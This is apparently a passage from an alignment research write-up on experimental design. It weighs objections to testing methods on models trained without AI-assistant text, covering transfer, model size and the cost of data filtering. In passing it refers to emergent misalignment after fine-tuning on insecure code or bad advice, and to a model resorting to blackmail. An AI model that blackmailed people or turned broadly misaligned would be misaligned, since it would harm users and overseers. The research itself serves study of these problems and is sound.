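Some researchers will object that every deployed model is contaminated, so results from clean models may not transfer. *Position* similarly warns that findings about base models don't automatically apply to instruction-tuned ones. In the two-by-two example, a developer who tested only the clean model would have rejected a method that prevents two thirds of the misbehaviour in its product.

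A clean experiment tests an explanation, and the run on the ordinary model in the other row tests whether the method is useful. Results from today's ordinary models may not transfer to later ones either, because the share of web pages with AI text is still growing. A team that knows how a method's effect changes with the amount of AI text in the training data has some basis for predicting its effect on the next base model.

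This reply doesn't help a developer who only has to ship one model. It also holds only if the explanation matters in practice. A method might create honesty from nothing in a clean model but work by selecting a character in every deployed model. The clean result would then be true but of little use to anyone training current models.

Size is a more serious problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on insecure code produced consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Even BLOOM falls short of that, and Talkie is less than a tenth of that size. If Talkie didn't become misaligned, we couldn't tell whether the cause was its lack of assistant text or its size.

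A team can guard against this by first finding an ordinary model of similar ability that does show the behaviour. This is easy for many traits, since models of 7 billion parameters or fewer already refuse requests, give in to pressure and adopt a judge's style. Even emergent misalignment may not need a large model, because the much smaller models in *Alignment Pretraining* also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. The threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein report may therefore apply mainly to insecure code and to their way of measuring the effect. Model size also varied with family and training history in their sample.

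This answer fails for behaviour that needs long planning or skilled tool use. As with Olmo and blackmail, the model first has to identify the opportunity, and no clean model is likely to do that reliably. Until someone trains a much larger clean model, claims about how such behaviour arises will have to rely on dose experiments and comparisons between ordinary models.

The last objection is that removing assistants from the training text also removes much else. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. Repeated pages replaced the removed text, so only about 454 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion training tokens were unique. A model with a 1930 cutoff differs from a current one far more than the filtered model does from an unfiltered one, and even Talkie's web-trained twin controls only for architecture and computation.

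Filtering seems to reduce a model's abilities only slightly. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48 percent on seven ability tests and the unfiltered one 49. The two-by-two design also subtracts each model's starting behaviour, so a clean model that is worse at everything by a fixed amount doesn't distort D. Dose experiments avoid the problem because they add assistant text to a model's training and change nothing else.

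Neither remedy is complete. Subtraction cancels a difference only if that difference has the same effect with and without the method. If a model with a 1930 cutoff learns less from examples about software because it has never read about computers, D will include that shortfall, which will look like an effect of assistants. Adding text can have side effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model with aligned documents throughout its training scored 74 percent on ARC-Easy, compared with 85 percent for the unfiltered model. The researchers think the new order of the data may partly explain the gap, but they lacked the resources to check with repeated runs.

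A second clean model with a different weakness would help more than further statistics on the first. For example, a team could pair a model trained on web pages from before November 2022 with a vintage model. The web pages cover computers and include some fiction about AI, while the vintage model's training data contains neither. If a method has the same weak effect on both models and a strong effect on current ones, missing knowledge of computers is unlikely to explain the difference, and assistant text becomes a much better explanation.
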